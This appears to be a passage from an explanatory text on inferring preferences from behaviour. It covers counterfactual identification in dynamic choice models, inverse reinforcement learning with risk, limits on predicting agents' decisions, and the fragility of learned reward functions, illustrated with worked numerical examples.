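Suppose a patient chooses a pill over an injection 88% of the time. With α = 1, this means they value the pill 2 units more than the injection, but the values could be 5 and 3, or 12 and 10. If the hospital makes the injection more pleasant and raises its value by 1 unit, the difference falls to 1 in both cases, and the patient takes the pill 73% of the time. If the injection's value instead rises by 10%, the difference falls to 1.7 in the first case and to 1 in the second, so the prediction is either 85% or 73%. We can't tell which is right from the past choices, because they depend only on the difference between the two values.

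When people plan ahead, the unknown levels also affect how they value the future. Kalouptsidi and colleagues take the payoffs of one reference option, J, as unknown and express the payoffs of every other option a in terms of them:

payoffs of a = M_a × payoffs of J + a term that the observed choices determine

M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

Here γ is the discount factor, I is the identity matrix, and F_a contains the probabilities of moving between situations under option a. Now suppose a policy multiplies the payoffs of each option by a matrix H_a and adds known amounts. The new behaviour is identified exactly when the unknown payoffs of J drop out, which requires

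H_a M_a = M′_a H_J

for every option a, where M′_a is M_a under the new transition probabilities. The added amounts don't appear in this condition, so they never cause a problem. In a one-period problem both M_a and M′_a equal I, so it is enough for the policy to multiply every option's payoffs in the same way.

The condition sorts common policy questions as follows:

| Change | Does past behaviour identify the new behaviour? |
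|---|---|
| Add known amounts to payoffs | Yes |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same number | Yes |
| Multiply different options' payoffs by different percentages | No |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for one option only | No |
| Give one group another group's payoffs for every option | Yes, if both face the same transition probabilities |
| Change the transition probabilities | Only in special cases |

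Past choices can be enough to predict how people will respond to a change in payoffs, but not who will benefit from it. If all payoffs double, past choices identify the effect on new choices, but the gain to the people affected depends on the level of their original payoffs, which past choices don't identify. If known amounts are added to the payoffs, past choices identify both the effect on new choices and the gain.

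#### A subsidy for new firms

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, leaving earns a scrap value of 10, and staying has a fixed cost of 5.5. A researcher who sees only the firm's choices and variable profits must assume a value for one of these numbers to estimate the others. Assuming that either the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly.

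| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with 0.9 off the entry cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

In the true model, the entry cost is 9, so a 10% subsidy is identical to a flat subsidy of 0.9. With the scrap value set to zero, entering looks less attractive, so the estimated entry cost must be negative to explain how often the firm enters. Taking 10% off a negative cost is a tax, so the model predicts less entry. With the fixed cost set to zero, the estimated entry cost is so large that a 10% subsidy makes it worthwhile for the firm to enter and leave repeatedly.

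A correct assumption about the form of the payoffs can make more predictions possible. If the researcher knows how demand affects profits, and the firm can't influence demand, the researcher can also identify the effect of a change in demand volatility. In the simulation, all three models then predict the same effect, even though their entry costs differ.

#### Farmers and fertiliser

The problem also arises with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated American landowners' costs of switching between crops and other uses. They first assumed that some of these costs were zero. Under that assumption, planting crops appeared to cost $722 an acre on land that had crops the year before and $2,584 on land that had a year off. They then used land prices to estimate the costs without the assumption, and rejected it based on the results. The new estimates were $1,229 and $1,119, which suggests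 that a year off makes planting slightly cheaper.

Both versions imply that a 10% rise in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by about 5.7%. They disagree about a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, which raises the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of leaving land without crops for a year. In the first version this benefit is negative, so the tax acts as a subsidy and cropland grows by 32%. In the second version, cropland shrinks. Comparing how well the two versions fitted past planting decisions would have given little warning of this disagreement.

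A researcher who can't justify the extra assumptions can report a range instead. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, show how to calculate it. For a single number, such as a policy's average effect on welfare, the values consistent with the data form an interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the researcher can predict that the effect is positive without knowing its exact size.

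### New risks

Suppose someone takes €50 for certain over a 50% chance of €100. If €0 has a utility of 0 and €100 a utility of 1, then €50 has a utility of at least 0.5 for them. They would also take €60 over the same gamble, since more money is better. But we can't predict whether they would take €40 over the gamble, or still take €50 if the chance of winning rose to 60%.

Lazzati and Metelli study this problem for a series of decisions in which the person maximises the expected utility of the total reward. Their choices can then depend on how much they have already earned. Someone who has earned nothing so far might choose a safe €50 over a chance of €150, but take the risk if they have already earned €1,000.

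They prove that in some problems, two utility functions both fit everything the person does but have no optimal policy in common once the probabilities change. The same can happen when the rewards change. The ambiguity also matters for an assistant, because a policy can be almost perfect under one fitted function and much worse under another, even in the original problem. Only one utility function would fit if the observer could see all the optimal policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards, but that is far more data than anyone could collect.

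#### Finding utilities that fit

Lazzati and Metelli's first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests whether a given utility function fits the observed behaviour. For each environment, it calculates how much expected utility the behaviour loses compared with the best policy under that function, then adds up the losses. The function passes if the total is below a chosen tolerance, which allows for errors in the data. With a tolerance of 0.01, the patient's observed strategy would fit any u between about 0.26 and 0.73, instead of only those between 1/3 and 2/3. This wider range makes the prediction uncertain for more new gambles.

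The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, looks for one function that fits. It starts with a guess and finds the best policy under it, then compares the totals this policy produces with the totals the person reaches. It raises the utility of totals that the person reaches more often than the policy does and lowers the utility of those they reach less often. It then adjusts the function so that more money is never worse and the utility doesn't rise too steeply, and repeats. At the end, it averages the functions it has tried.

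With enough data, the average is close to the feasible set. But it may not be close to the true utility function, because the algorithm cannot distinguish between functions that fit equally well. Halving the allowed error requires roughly 4 times as many records to test one function, and 16 times as many for the guarantee that covers the search.

#### The experiment

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in a small five-step problem, given the situation and the money earned so far. Ten of them gave answers that depended on the money earned. Standard inverse reinforcement learning models can't represent this dependence, so the result is some evidence for including past earnings in the model.

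The experiment was a proof of concept, and the answers were hypothetical. All the participants faced a single environment, so the experiment couldn't test whether the fitted utilities would predict their choices in another. On these answers, TRACTOR-UL converged fastest with very large steps, which the researchers attribute partly to how many utility functions fit. In simulations with several environments, fewer functions fit and the best step size could be much smaller.

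### What the decision maker expects to happen

Exact utilities are not enough to predict a choice if the observer doesn't know what the decision maker expects in the new situation. Suppose a drug could change the patient's test result from s2 to s1, and all the patient's earlier choices fit both the belief that the result itself affects recovery and the belief that it is only a sign of how ill they are. With u = 0.6, s1 is worth 0.08 more than s2, so if the patient thinks the result affects recovery, they should be willing to accept some side effects from the drug. If they think it is only a sign, they have no reason to change it.

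Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict in such cases. They study an AI system whose utility the observer can measure, so only its beliefs about cause and effect are unknown. The system maximises expected utility, and its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the original environment. The new environment fixes a variable Z at a value z.

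If utility Y is either 0 or 1 and the system has no other information about the case, the smallest advantage that decision d could have over decision d* in the new environment is

P(z and Y = 1 under d) + P(z and Y = 0 under d*) − 1

where the probabilities come from the original environment. If this number is positive, the observer can be sure that the system won't choose d*. If it is zero or negative, there are beliefs that fit all the data under which d is no better. The full theorem covers utilities anywhere between 0 and 1 and systems that see some information before deciding.

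In their example, the system chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among these patients, the new treatment always works and the old one works half the time. Now the system has to treat people whose blood pressure another drug has made good. It may seem obvious that it will choose the new treatment, but the bound is

0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

For the 40% whose blood pressure was already good, the new treatment is better by 0.5, which contributes 0.2 to the average. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The old treatment might work for all of them and the new one for none, or the reverse, so the new treatment's average advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out the old treatment only if more than two thirds of patients already had good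 blood pressure.

Data from several environments narrow the range. If the system learns that something about Z has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data they have. Small departures from the assumptions widen the range without making it useless. In the medical example, allowing the system's beliefs to be off by up to 0.1 lowers the bound from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the system pursues a goal of its own that agrees with the measured one at least 90% of the time when the treatment works, Bellot and colleagues get a bound of −0.64.

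These bounds rely on almost no assumptions about cause and effect. An influence diagram usually relies on much stronger ones, such as that the outcome depends on the test result and the second treatment in the same way regardless of what led to that result. Predictions from a diagram can therefore be much more precise, but only if the decision maker shares those assumptions.

### Rare outcomes that become common

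An estimated utility function can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad choice in a new situation. Suppose 1% of recorded patients suffered nerve damage, which has a true utility of 0, but the observer estimates it at 1 and gets everything else right. The average error over the records is 0.01. If a new treatment always causes nerve damage and the best alternative has an expected utility of 0.9, an assistant using the estimates would choose the new treatment, with a regret of 0.9.

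More generally, if an outcome makes up a share q of the data and the average error is ε, the error for that outcome can be as large as ε/q. The earlier guarantee that regret is at most 2ε doesn't apply, because it requires every utility to be within ε of the truth. These errors are more dangerous for an assistant than for someone who only predicts choices, because an assistant that searches through many options will tend to find those whose utility it overestimates.

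*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, looked for related failures in simulated control tasks. Researchers usually judge a learned reward function by the performance of the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished function to train new agents from scratch, and found that this could fail. A new agent may try things that the first agent had stopped doing by the time the function was finished.

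### Testing predictions on new choices

The usual way to test a model is to fit it to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. If the observer holds back random records of the patient with u = 0.6, estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 both predict them perfectly, and so does a list of the choices, "a2, then b2", with no utilities. To tell these models apart, the observer has to hold back whole situations, such as every choice involving a particular gamble.

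Researchers can run a different check on simulated data, because they know the true utilities. Grzeskiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, developed PEARL, an algorithm that learns a flexible utility function from what consumers buy, partly to predict the effects of taxes, subsidies and tariffs. PEARL did better than a benchmark method on simulated data, both with and without noise. But simulated consumers are built to have a utility function, so this result can't show how well PEARL would predict real consumers' choices.

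With real people, the utility model itself may be wrong. Recall the logit patient with u = 0.6 and α = 20 whose habit gives b1 a default probability of 80%. The model without habit that matches their choices has u = 0.748 and α = 12.08, which we rounded earlier to 0.75 and 12. Now suppose b2 improves, so that after s2 it brings full recovery 70% of the time instead of 60%, and no recovery 20% of the time instead of 30%. We can compare two predictions with what the patient does:

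| | Chance of b2 after s2, before | After b2 improves |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient does | 36% | 80% |
| Utility model without habit | 36% | 65% |
| Past frequency, with no utilities | 36% | 36% |

The utility model is wrong about the patient's preferences and choice sensitivity, and it underestimates the effect of the improvement. It still predicts much better than the past frequency does, because it includes patients' liking for full recovery. A model that predicts choices directly would need to learn this from examples. If it had been trained on the patient's choices between many versions of b1 and b2, it could also have learned that they take b1 more often than b1's outcomes would suggest, without anyone having to identify habit as a possible cause.
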